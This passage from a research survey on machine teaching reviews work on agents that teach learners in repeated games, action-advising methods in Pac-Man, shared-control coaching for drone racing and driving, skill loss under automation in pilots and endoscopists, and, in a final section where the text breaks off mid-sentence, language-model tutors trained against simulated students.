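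The two values are the student's whole state $s$. Let $\rho(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the student picks action $a$, and let $\tau(s, a, u)$ be the student's next state if the teacher plays $u$. The teacher then faces a Markov decision process with

$$P(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_{a\,:\,\tau(s,a,u)=s'} \rho(a \mid s), \qquad U(s) = \sum_{a} \rho(a \mid s)\, v(a)$$

where $v(a)$ is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that solving this process gives the optimal teaching policy, provided that the teacher knows the student's state. The solution also gives an upper limit on how much any agent can influence that student.

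The teacher's best move depends on the student's current values. Suppose $T = 1$ and the student values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates with probability 0.73. If the teacher cooperates, the student's expected chance of cooperating in the next round is 0.75. If the teacher defects, that chance drops to 0.50, mostly because a student that cooperates loses 13 points. With the two values swapped, the student will probably defect. The teacher should defect too, because this gives a 0.35 chance of cooperation in the next round, compared with 0.21 if it cooperates.

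The full calculation extends more than one round ahead. With the values divided into about 40,000 states, it took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. At temperatures of 1 or below, the resulting teacher got the student to cooperate almost always. With another blind Q-learner in the teacher's role, the student cooperated at most about 80 per cent of the time.

A full Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 that remembers the previous round distinguishes four situations and stores two values for each. An optimal policy for teaching it would need about $10^{18}$ states, so Brafman and Tennenholtz instead tried tit-for-tat, a simple rule in which the teacher repeats the student's last move. Tit-for-tat had worked badly with the blind learner, but the full Q-learner cooperated almost 100 per cent of the time at temperatures above 3.

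The difference comes from how much the student cares about the next round. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that both players currently cooperate about half the time and look two rounds ahead. For the payoffs above, their measure of the advantage of cooperating is

$$\bigl[10 - 13 + \gamma(10 + 13)\bigr] - \bigl[13 - 6 + \gamma(-13 - 6)\bigr] = 42\gamma - 10$$

which is positive if $\gamma$ is above 0.24. The blind learner in effect has $\gamma = 0$, so a punishment in the next round does not count against the defection that caused it. Across games with various payoffs and discount factors, a negative measure nearly always meant that students cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time. Above 8, most cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time, but between 0 and 8 the measure predicted little.

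Tit-for-tat also depends on the student experimenting. When the temperature started high and fell quickly, a second Q-learner was a better teacher than tit-for-tat. All these scores measure cooperation only while the teacher is playing. The student learns that defecting against this teacher leads to lower payoffs, which may not be true with players it meets later.

### Answers that steer a learner's questions

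Machine teaching means finding data that bring a learning algorithm to a target with as little effort as possible. In most research, the teacher chooses the whole data set. Peltola and colleagues studied a learner that asks its own questions, so the teacher controls only the answers. In each round, the learner picks one of several options and the teacher answers yes or no. The learner uses these answers to estimate $\theta$, a set of weights that link an option's features to its chance of a reward.

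When a learner asks about an option, a naive teacher answers yes with the same probability that the option gives a reward. A planning teacher treats the history of questions and answers as the state, its next answer as the action, and the quality of the learner's later choices as its own reward. In one example, ten options lie in a row, with a low peak of reward towards one end and a higher peak towards the other. The learner's first question is about option 6, which gives a reward 6 per cent of the time. A naive teacher will almost certainly answer no. The planning teacher answers yes, because the learner will probably try an option near the higher peak next.

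A learner that expects such planning can read the answers differently. It assumes that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational:

$$p(y \mid h, \theta) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q^*(h, y; \theta)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the history up to the question, $y$ is the answer, and $Q^*$ is the value of that answer to a teacher who knows the true weights are $\theta$. The learner then infers the weights from the answer, much as a pragmatic robot infers a person's goal from their action.

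Suppose a learner knows that one of two options gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but not which is which. It asks a teacher about option A, and the teacher says yes. If the teacher is naive and just reports the outcome of one random trial, the probability that A is better rises from 0.5 to $0.8/(0.8+0.3) \approx 0.73$. If the teacher plans its answers and steers the learner to the better option 95 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.95. But a naive teacher says yes to the worse option 30 per cent of the time, and a learner that mistook it for a planning teacher would then be 95 per cent sure of the wrong option.

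Peltola and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the learner had to find words related to a target among 100 words. A planning teacher helped even a learner that took answers at face value, and helped a teacher-aware learner more. Planning three or four answers ahead brought a further gain. When a teacher-aware learner met a naive teacher, however, it did markedly worse than an ordinary learner would have. As a safeguard, they gave the learner a mixture of both teacher models:

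$$p(y \mid h, \theta, \alpha) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{naive}}(y \mid \theta) + \alpha\, p_{\text{planning}}(y \mid h, \theta)$$

The learner infers the weight $\alpha$ along with $\theta$. With $\alpha$ fixed at one half, the yes in the example above would raise the probability for option A to 0.83. In the simulations, the mixture did about as well as the correct model with either teacher.

Ten students and researchers then acted as the teacher. For each of 20 target words, they answered 15 questions of the form "Is this word relevant?", once for a learner with the mixture and once for a learner that took answers literally. They didn't know which was which. The mixture learner collected more reward, and the difference was significant after 12 questions ($p < 0.01$). So people answer partly to steer the learner, and a machine can use this. The study didn't test the reverse case, in which a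 person must work out why a machine gave a certain answer. A pupil who took the planning teacher's yes literally would form a false belief about option 6.

### Advice on a budget

A teacher that watches a student practise can suggest the next action. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, chose this form of teaching because the two need to share only a set of actions, so the student could be a person. They limited the number of suggestions, since people have limited patience and attention, and compared four ways of spending them:

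- **Early advising** uses up the budget in the first situations the student meets.
- **Importance advising** waits for situations where the choice of action matters.
- **Mistake correcting** has the student announce each action and steps in only when an important one is wrong.
- **Predictive advising** does the same with a prediction of the student's action, learned from the student's earlier moves.

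The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action according to the teacher's own values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the quiet give-way line from the section on choice models, braking has a value of 2 and rolling through has a value of 1, so the importance is 1. If a cyclist is coming, the value of rolling through drops to −3 and the importance rises to 5. With a threshold of 3, the instructor speaks only when a cyclist is coming.

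Importance advising isn't always the best use of a suggestion, because its score leaves out how likely the pupil is to make a mistake. A Boltzmann-rational pupil with $\beta = 1$ rolls through the empty junction 27 per cent of the time, but does so in front of a cyclist only 0.7 per cent of the time. The expected immediate gain from advice is $0.27 \times 1 = 0.27$ at the empty junction and $0.007 \times 5 \approx 0.03$ with the cyclist. For a pupil who forgets to look 30 per cent of the time, whatever is coming, the gains are 0.3 at the empty junction and 1.5 with the cyclist. Importance advising therefore suits people whose mistakes come from missing knowledge or bad habits.

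Torrey and Taylor tested the methods on simulated students, mainly in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids four ghosts. The student trained for 1,000 games, and the teacher could give advice 1,000 times in total, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. They measured progress in separate games where the student neither learned nor received advice, so the scores reflect what it could do alone.

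When teacher and student represented the game in the same way, mistake correcting worked better than importance advising, which worked better than early advising. Predictive advising either fell between importance advising and mistake correcting or matched mistake correcting. The comparison slightly favours these methods over early advising, which has no parameter to tune, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best result.

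Prediction was harder when the student saw the game differently. One teacher predicted only 61 per cent of such a student's moves, and predictive advising then did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the predictions were right 44 to 59 per cent of the time and gave no consistent advantage. The student's behaviour changes as it learns, so old observations soon become misleading and the teacher has few recent ones to use.

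A teacher can help even a student that has more potential than the teacher. In Pac-Man, some students used features that allow scores of about 3,800 points, while their teachers used features that allow about 2,600. Early and importance advising gave these students no significant benefit, but correcting mistaken moves that the students announced or the teachers predicted sped up their learning. These students eventually outscored their teachers.

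### Learning when to advise

Instead of fixing a threshold, a teacher can learn when to speak. Its action is then to advise or stay silent, and its state includes the student's situation and the remaining budget. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an algorithm of this type called Q-Teaching. Each piece of advice earns the teacher

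$$r_T = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, \hat a)$$

where $a^*$ is the advised action and $\hat a$ is the one the student was about to take. Staying silent earns nothing. If $\hat a$ is the second-best action and almost as good as the best, the advice earns little, even in a situation where a third action would be disastrous. When students don't announce their actions, as human players in a fast game could hardly do, Q-Teaching substitutes the worst available action for $\hat a$. The reward then equals the importance score, and its weakness returns.

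Ideally, this reward would use the values that the student will hold after learning. Fachantidis and colleagues explain why with an example of two situations that the teacher can tell apart but the student can't. Advice that relies on the distinction may work once, but the student can't keep applying it. Similarly, a driving instructor who brakes differently on wet and greasy roads should teach one rule that is safe on both to a pupil who can't feel the difference. But nobody knows the student's final values in advance, so the algorithm uses the teacher's.

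Fachantidis and colleagues also asked who should give the advice. They trained six Pac-Man players. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors, and the sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and compares each reward with the long-run average. The table shows how they did on their own over 500 games. The last column is the standard deviation divided by the average, so lower values mean more consistent play.

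| Player | Average score | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 2,668 | 0.47 |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.6$ | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 0.28 |

Each player then advised new students once every four steps until it had given 1,000 suggestions. The two most consistent players, R-learning and $\gamma = 0.999$, were the most helpful teachers for every student, although one of them had the lowest score. Matching the discount factors of teacher and student did not help. A student with $\gamma = 0.2$ did significantly worse with a teacher that had the same discount factor than with no teacher.

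Consistency may matter because the student makes its own moves after each suggestion, so the advice has to be good whatever the student does next. The evidence is modest. Among 30 further teachers trained in the same way, relative variation correlated at only −0.3 with the student's score. The teacher's own average score correlated at 0.3, which narrowly missed significance.

The long-term aim of this research was to teach humans, and *Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues, 2014) adapted the advising methods for them. It reports that the new methods improved people's learning in Pac-Man, and that some of these methods also outperformed the original algorithms when one program taught another. The result supports action advice as a form of teaching that people can use, but does not show whether a suggestion such as "go left now" also works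 in tasks where the pupil needs to understand the reason.

### Plans that work only on the simulated learner

The most striking example of an optimal plan that depends on its learner is another experiment by Brafman and Tennenholtz. Two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds, and each can push hard or gently. The student's payoffs are:

| | Teacher pushes hard | Teacher pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
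| Student pushes hard | 3 | 2 |
| Student pushes gently | 6 | 1 |

The teacher's goal is to maximise the total number of hard pushes that it and the student make. If it always pushes gently, the student learns to push hard, but the total cannot exceed 10,000. Two learning agents without a teacher made 7,618 hard pushes. The best plan was for the teacher to push gently for a certain number of rounds, until the student had learned to push hard, and then to push hard as well. The student mostly kept pushing hard, and the total was far higher.

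Once the teacher pushes hard, though, the student would earn twice as much by pushing gently. The plan works because this student is a blind Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.001. Suppose it values hard pushes at 3 and gentle ones at 1. It would need to push gently 511 times, earning 6 each time, before it valued gentle pushes more. A student with a learning rate of 0.5 would need to do so only once. People can often learn from a single surprising reward, so a person in the student's place would probably start pushing gently soon after the teacher began pushing hard.

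Tit-for-tat is less fragile because the student learns something true. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is the best reply to a teacher that repeats the student's moves, and a faster learner would only find this out sooner. A designer can test a teaching plan by asking whether it would still work on a student who already understood exactly what the teacher was doing. The block-pushing plan fails this test, and so does the misleading yes about option 6 if the student takes it at face value.

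Advice can also fail because the person doesn't carry on as the teacher would. The value $Q(s,a)$ is calculated as if the teacher's own policy chose every later action. Suppose a Pac-Man teacher values luring the ghosts into a corner at 100 points and a safe retreat at 60. If the player goes back to old habits after the first step, the lure is worth only 20. A player who has a 30 per cent chance of completing the manoeuvre can expect $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 20 = 44$ points from it and would do better to retreat. Fachantidis and colleagues argue that far-sighted advice may mislead human players in this way, because people often think only a moment ahead in fast games. In their own experiments with simulated students, however, the far-sighted teacher ($\gamma = 0.999$) helped even the most short-sighted ones. They also assume that students always follow advice, but people sometimes ignore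 it.

Advice can also be less effective when the student tends to explore. Torrey and Taylor found that students with high initial expectations of untried actions were slow to repeat advised actions, because they tried the others first. Their experiments used students with low initial expectations, who benefit much more from advice. A teacher that assumes low expectations may use up its whole advice budget on a person who is still exploring.

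Researchers have tested several safeguards, mostly in simulation. A teacher that predicts the student's moves from behaviour can notice when its model of the student is wrong, but it needs enough recent data. Choosing a consistent player as the teacher makes harmful advice less likely when it is unknown how the student discounts the future. The mixture of teacher models protects a learner that may have misjudged its teacher. It is the only one of these safeguards tested with people, who acted as the teachers. For a teacher that may have misjudged its learner, Peltola and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the learner in the planning problem, as in a Bayes-adaptive model, but they did not test this.

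Another approach adjusts the material to what is known about people. *Robot Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) starts from the observation that people infer what others want from selected demonstrations, in a way that resembles inverse reinforcement learning. A robot can therefore look for the demonstrations from which such a learner could infer the most about the robot's preferences. The most informative demonstration may be too complicated for a person, so the method also favours demonstrations that are simple or make a pattern easy to see. Both changes helped in user studies, but the results for scaffolding, which builds up from easier material to harder, were mixed.

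## Coaching through shared control

The teachers in the previous section supplied examples, answers or advice, and the learner carried out every action alone. In shared control, the executed action combines the person's command with the machine's, as in a car that corrects the driver's steering. This lets a machine teach skills that are hard to put into words, and lets a beginner practise manoeuvres that would otherwise end in a crash. But the machine can easily end up doing the task for the learner.

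Suppose a bend needs 30 degrees of steering. The pupil turns the wheel by 5 degrees, and the machine commands 30 with a weight of 0.8. The car steers by $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 5 = 25$ degrees and gets round the bend, slightly wide. To the pupil, 5 degrees seemed to work. Pupils can therefore credit a good result to their own wrong input, which Srivastava and colleagues give as a reason why useful assistance may teach so little.

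### Skill loss under assistance

People may also lose skills they already have if a machine takes over a task and they stop practising it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of their position deteriorated.

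Casner and colleagues found a similar split in 16 airline pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. In a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots could still follow a route by hand with few serious errors, but they did much worse without the computer that normally handles navigation. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb after an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. In another test, the experimenters secretly switched off the failure warnings and made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

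Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors ($r = 0.56$). This fits the idea that people keep a skill better if they follow what the automation is doing, although 16 pilots is a small sample for a correlation. Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so their results show which skills were weak but not how much those skills had declined.

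*Flying the Needles* (2016) found losses in manual control too. When 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, long-haul pilots were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as more than 10 knots or 300 feet, and would have missed a slight loss of precision. Long-haul crews also make fewer flights per month, so automation is probably not the only cause.

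In medicine, the main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled afterwards and that the workload might explain the drop.

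*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
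| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The apparent lasting gain in the 36.3 per cent figure disappears when the analysis allows for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Some of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they were tested without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. More important for a teacher, the software helped beginners while it was on but left them with no detectable extra skill.

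The evidence on driving is less direct. *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills*, a review from the automotive research centre CAR, reports that people who take back control from automation then drive worse than people who drove manually throughout. This may be because they lost attention rather than skill. The review says only that prolonged use of automation may reduce drivers' skill.

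### An invented example of the trade-off

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how help can improve results now and worsen them later. Working alone, a novice succeeds at a manoeuvre with probability 0.4, and a skilled pupil succeeds with probability 0.9. With the machine's help, either succeeds with probability 0.95. Each attempt turns a novice into a skilled pupil with probability 0.02 if the machine helps and 0.10 if it doesn't. Skilled pupils stay skilled.

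Over 20 attempts, constant help gives $20 \times 0.95 = 19$ expected successes. A pupil who practises alone can expect

$$\sum_{t=0}^{19} \bigl(0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.9^{t}\bigr) \approx 13.6$$

Afterwards, however, the first pupil succeeds alone with probability $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 0.57$, and the second with probability $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.84$. The machine can also help with half of the attempts:

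| Help during practice | Expected successes in 20 attempts | Success alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 19.0 | 0.57 |
| First 10 attempts only | 15.8 | 0.76 |
| Last 10 attempts only | 15.2 | 0.76 |
| Never | 13.6 | 0.84 |

Helping first and withdrawing later works better than the reverse, because help adds most while the pupil is still likely to be a novice, but the order doesn't affect the pupil's final skill.

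The example also shows when coaching isn't worth the successes lost during practice. Constant help produced 5.4 more successes during practice than no help. If both pupils then stop learning, the one who practised alone makes up this deficit in about 20 further attempts. But if both continue alone and keep learning at the rate of 0.10, the pupil who had help loses only about 2.7 successes while catching up, which is less than the 5.4 gained during practice. Coaching is therefore most valuable when the person will have to perform alone without much time to catch up, as in an emergency.

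The crucial assumption is that people learn more slowly with help. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption in its simulation, which uses a much lower learning rate when an AI assists and adds a gradual loss of skill from disuse. Neither calculation is evidence that people learn this way.

### The coaching game

Wang and colleagues model this trade-off as a partially observable stochastic game between a learner $L$ and a coach $C$, with an added latent skill level $\theta$. In the assistance game, $\theta$ stood for the person's goal, but here it takes one of several ordered values from 0, the lowest skill, to 1, expert mastery. The learner and the coach choose their actions $a^L$ and $a^C$ from the same set and receive separate observations, $o^L$ and $o^C$. The transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a^L, a^C)$ covers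 both the physical state and the skill, so the coach's actions can affect what the learner can do later. The coach cannot see $\theta$ and keeps a belief about it.

At each step, the learner earns the task reward $r_t$ for the action that the two of them produce together. The coach's reward $r^C_t$ is the value of independence, the return that the learner could expect if the coach stopped helping now and never resumed:

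$$r^C_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \;\big|\; s_t,\ \theta_t,\ \text{no help from time } t \text{ on}\,\bigr]$$

In the invented example, with a reward of 1 per success and $\gamma = 0.9$, independence is worth 9.0 to a skilled pupil and 6.4 to a novice. The novice's figure includes what they would still learn by practising alone. The expected value of independence is 7.2 after 20 attempts with constant help and 8.7 after 20 without help.

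Wang and colleagues call the game non-cooperative because the players have different rewards, though both gain when the learner improves. Their interests conflict over help, because a learner who wants a fast lap will accept every correction, while the coach gains nothing from a fast lap that the learner couldn't fly alone. Assistance games can be turned into a single-agent problem because the players share a reward, so that shortcut doesn't work here.

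The coach's objective differs slightly from the teacher's objective in the first section, which counts only performance after the last lesson. The coach receives the value of independence at every step, so it also gains by making the learner competent early.

### Training the coach

Calculating the value of independence takes a lot of computation, because a simulator would have to work out at every moment what would happen if the coach left. Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating the learner as part of the environment, so the coach's problem becomes a POMDP. Their method, Learning to Coach (L2C), needs an expert program for the task, a rule for combining commands, a simulated learner, and a reward that is easier to compute.

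The executed action is a blend of the expert's command and the learner's:

$$a = \lambda \odot \pi^*(o^C) + (1-\lambda) \odot a^L$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert policy, and $\odot$ means that each control has its own weight in $\lambda$. A weight of 0 leaves that control to the learner and a weight of 1 gives it to the expert. For example, with a weight of 0.75 on roll, the drone receives 0.5 if the learner commands 0.2 and the expert would command 0.6. The coach chooses only the weights, so it doesn't have to learn to fly. It can also leave roll to a learner who has mastered it while still helping with yaw (turning the nose left or right).

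Wang and colleagues also trained the expert to be easy to copy. An expert rewarded only for racing well flew fast but made turns that a beginner could hardly follow. They therefore rewarded the expert for facing the next gate and penalised high speed, steep tilt and rapid turning.

The simulated learner is Boltzmann-rational, with a rationality parameter that grows with skill, so a beginner's commands scatter more widely around the best command than an expert's. A real beginner may make the same mistake at every gate, such as turning too late. The simulated learner also chooses its commands the same way whether or not the coach will correct them, so it never learns that it can relax and let the coach steer. Training therefore omits the conflict that makes the game non-cooperative.

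The learner's skill changes according to a skill automaton, a ladder of skill levels with a probability for each move. After a success, the learner moves up with probability $\alpha_S(\theta)$, down with probability $\beta_S(\theta)$, and otherwise stays at the same level. After a failure, the learner moves up with probability $\alpha_F(\theta)$. Beginners gain most from success, advanced learners gain more from failure than beginners do, and skill becomes harder to lose as it grows. Wang and colleagues chose these trends for pedagogical reasons and varied the exact rates between training episodes so the coach would train with many kinds of learner.

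If we leave out the loss of skill, the chance of moving up is

$$p_{\uparrow}(\theta) = p_{\text{succ}}(\theta)\,\alpha_S(\theta) + \bigl(1 - p_{\text{succ}}(\theta)\bigr)\,\alpha_F(\theta)$$

where $p_{\text{succ}}$ is the chance of success with this coach. Suppose a beginner has $\alpha_S = 0.10$ and $\alpha_F = 0.02$, and help raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.95. The chance of moving up then rises from 0.052 to 0.096, so the coach should help. Suppose an advanced learner has $\alpha_S = 0.03$ and $\alpha_F = 0.12$, and help raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95. The chance of moving up falls from 0.057 to 0.035, so the coach should hold back.

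Unlike the invented example, where help itself slowed learning, the automaton has rates that depend on skill and outcome but not on how much help produced the outcome. A beginner whom the coach steers through a gate therefore learns as much as one who flew through it alone. The trained coach gave a beginner more help than an intermediate learner, which is sensible but follows largely from the assumed rates.

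In training, the coach's reward is the change in skill, $\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final skill minus the initial skill. Wang and colleagues prove that this substitute leads towards the right objective if the value of independence, averaged over a fixed set of starting positions, does not fall as skill rises. Under that condition, if one coach gives the learner at least as high a chance of moving up as another coach does at every skill level, it also achieves at least as high a value of independence over time. The averaging prevents a coach from raising its score by leaving the drone in an easy position.

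The proof assumes that skill never decreases, so it excludes the skill loss that motivated the work. Wang and colleagues note that a version with skill loss would need additional conditions. The result also can't rank two coaches if one is better with beginners and the other with advanced learners.

Despite its long-term objective, the coach is trained over a short horizon. It acts 50 times per second with a discount factor of 0.99, so an improvement ten seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one. Each training episode also ends when the skill level changes. The short horizon does little harm if skill is a single scale, where the next level up is always the right target. It would be a serious limitation for a pupil who has to learn clutch control before hill starts, because training doesn't reward the coach for preparing the pupil for a later skill.

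### Forty minutes of drone racing

Wang and colleagues tested the coach with 33 people who steered a simulated racing drone through 12 gates, each a metre wide, on a figure-of-eight course. Nearly all had little or no experience with drones. Learning all four controls in one session would have been too hard, so the participants controlled only roll and yaw, while the program handled thrust and pitch, even in the "unassisted" laps.

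Each participant flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with one of three coaches, which took about 40 minutes, then two more laps alone. All groups saw the same visual cues and heard the same kind of spoken advice. The coaches differed in how they blended commands:

- **L2C** adjusted its help to the learner's estimated skill and to the drone's situation.
- **Rule-based fading** reduced its help on a fixed schedule.
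- **Minimally invasive assistance** changed the learner's commands as little as possible while keeping the drone safe and on course. It is an assistant, not a teacher.

L2C estimated the learner's skill at each gate from how quickly they passed it. The coach's help distorts these times, so the learner also flew one lap alone after every three coached laps to measure their unassisted skill.

The table shows the average improvement between the laps before and after coaching, with the $p$-value for the change within each group of 11 people.

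| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| L2C | 27.9% ($p = 0.005$) | 3.52 ($p < 0.001$) |
| Rule-based fading | 11.3% ($p = 0.21$) | 2.00 ($p = 0.027$) |
| Minimally invasive assistance | 6.2% ($p = 0.62$) | 1.11 ($p = 0.38$) |

The L2C group also gave higher ratings for safety, improvement, control and satisfaction.

The abstract claims significant gains over the other coaches, but the direct comparisons don't support that wording. L2C did better in all four by a medium to large margin, with $p$-values between 0.09 and 0.16. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small groups, which is plausible. Still, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the groups differ.

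The study also had no group that practised without a coach. People would probably improve at an unfamiliar task in 40 minutes by themselves, so we can't tell how much of the 27.9 per cent came from the coaching. L2C may even have been worse than no help, since in a driving study that did include such a group, practice alone improved lap times the most.

### Nudging people towards places where they can learn

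That driving study comes from Srivastava and colleagues. Their method, Proximal State Nudging (PSN), estimates where in the task a person can learn and steers them there. The idea comes from psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. PSN needs no skill automaton or other explicit model of how people learn.

The learnability of a state $s$ is the difference between the reward that people can expect from there with help and without it:

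$$\phi(s) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}\bigl[R \mid s\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{alone}}\bigl[R \mid s\bigr]$$

The method then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver who enters a bend at moderate speed can expect 80 points with help and 50 alone. On a straight road the figures are 95 and 93, and in a hopeless skid they are 10 and 8. The bend has the largest gap, so PSN would guide the driver towards it.

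At each planning step, the program generates several possible paths $\tau$ of length $T$ and scores them by

$$J(\tau) = w_1\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \phi(s_i) + w_2\, R(\tau)$$

The method takes the first action of the best path. In the experiments both weights were 0.5, so learnability and performance counted equally. The method also reduces the machine's share of control from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\,(1-\phi(s))$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the machine's share is 0.72 where learnability is 0.1 and 0.16 where it is 0.8. The driver therefore has the most freedom where practice should be most useful, and the results there depend mainly on the driver's commands.

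However, the score measures how much help improves the result, not how much people learn. If the helper is strong enough to rescue the car from a skid, the score will be high for skids too, even if no beginner could learn the manoeuvre. The method depends on a helper that isn't too much better than the student, or on a level of assistance at which the hardest situations still go wrong even with help.

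Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students in LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft with three engines. The students were reinforcement learning programs that trained for 300 attempts, and the method updated its estimate of learnability every 30 attempts. When later tested alone, students who had trained with PSN landed more often and earned more reward than students who had trained with any of three other kinds of assistance, or with none. They also crashed far less during training than students who practised alone. The helper's share of control in these tests was only 0.1. Higher shares did not improve assisted landings and made students worse on their own.

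Two driving-simulator studies followed, each with 30 people. In both, ten people practised with PSN, ten with ordinary blended control and ten alone. The machine's share in blended control was 0.8, far higher than in the simulation. In the racing study, each person drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. In the parking study, each person made two attempts alone, then four practice attempts, then four attempts alone, half of them from an angle they had not tried before.

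| | PSN compared with blended control | PSN compared with practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similarly few | Less than half as many |
| Parking: improvement alone | Larger, mainly from the new angle | Larger, mainly from the new angle |
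| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Significantly fewer |

PSN's clearest success is over blended control. The improvement from the new parking angle was more than seven times as large, although such multiples can be misleading when the other group barely improved. PSN did less well against practice alone. Racers who practised alone learned more about reducing lap time, but they had more collisions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these racers concentrated on lap time and neglected smooth driving, but everyone had been asked to minimise lap time. Collisions matter little in a simulator, so the case for PSN is strongest on real roads and in aircraft, where learners can't safely fail.

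The version that people used was also simpler than the one for simulated students. Srivastava and colleagues estimated learnability beforehand from other novices, using 50 recorded drives for racing and 272 parking attempts by 17 people, and kept the estimates fixed for the hour. The program could respond to a driver's position and speed, but it did not track what that driver had learned. L2C did track each learner's progress for each gate, but it relied on an assumed automaton to turn its estimates into coaching decisions. Nobody has compared the two methods directly, and their results come from different tasks.

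### Retention over months

Both research groups tested people in the same session as the practice, so their results don't show whether the skill lasts or fades by the following week, as it does for the forgetful pupil in the section on learning models. Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies of retention.

The aviation results suggest that how long learning lasts may depend on the skill. A feel for the drone's controls could last for months if people practise enough at the start, but 40 minutes is far less than a pilot's training. Knowing when to brake for a bend, or what to do when an instrument fails, may need more frequent practice. A coach that tests only steering at the end of a session would miss this difference.

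Neither study measured skill loss over prolonged use, although both present such loss as a reason for their methods. Their participants were learning new tasks, so the experiments compared how much skill they gained. To find out whether a coach preserves skill, researchers would have to let experienced people use it for months, then test them without assistance and compare them with people who had used ordinary assistance or none. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial comes closer to this design because it tested the same doctors before and after a long period with AI, but it had no parallel control group and its software was built to find polyps, not to teach.

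## Language-model tutors and simulated students

Language-model tutors readily do too much of the student's thinking by stating the answer, because developers train language models mainly to answer questions. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of such tutors, models tuned to give direct answers can score high on task success but low on teaching quality. Reinforcement learning can change this behaviour, but it takes many thousands of practice conversations. Few schools could supply that many, so designers use a second language model to play the student, and the tutor learns whatever works on that model.

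### A dialogue as an episode

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor this way on maths problems with a single numerical answer. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the tutor's next message. The student model stays fixed throughout training, so its replies are part of the transition rule. The tutor started as Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and the student was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of the model behind Centaur.

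The tutor receives its reward only when the conversation ends. The student model then answers the problem $K$ times with the conversation in front of it, and $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct answers. A third model judges whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether it was helpful. It gives each verdict twice, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all four are favourable and 0 otherwise. The reward is

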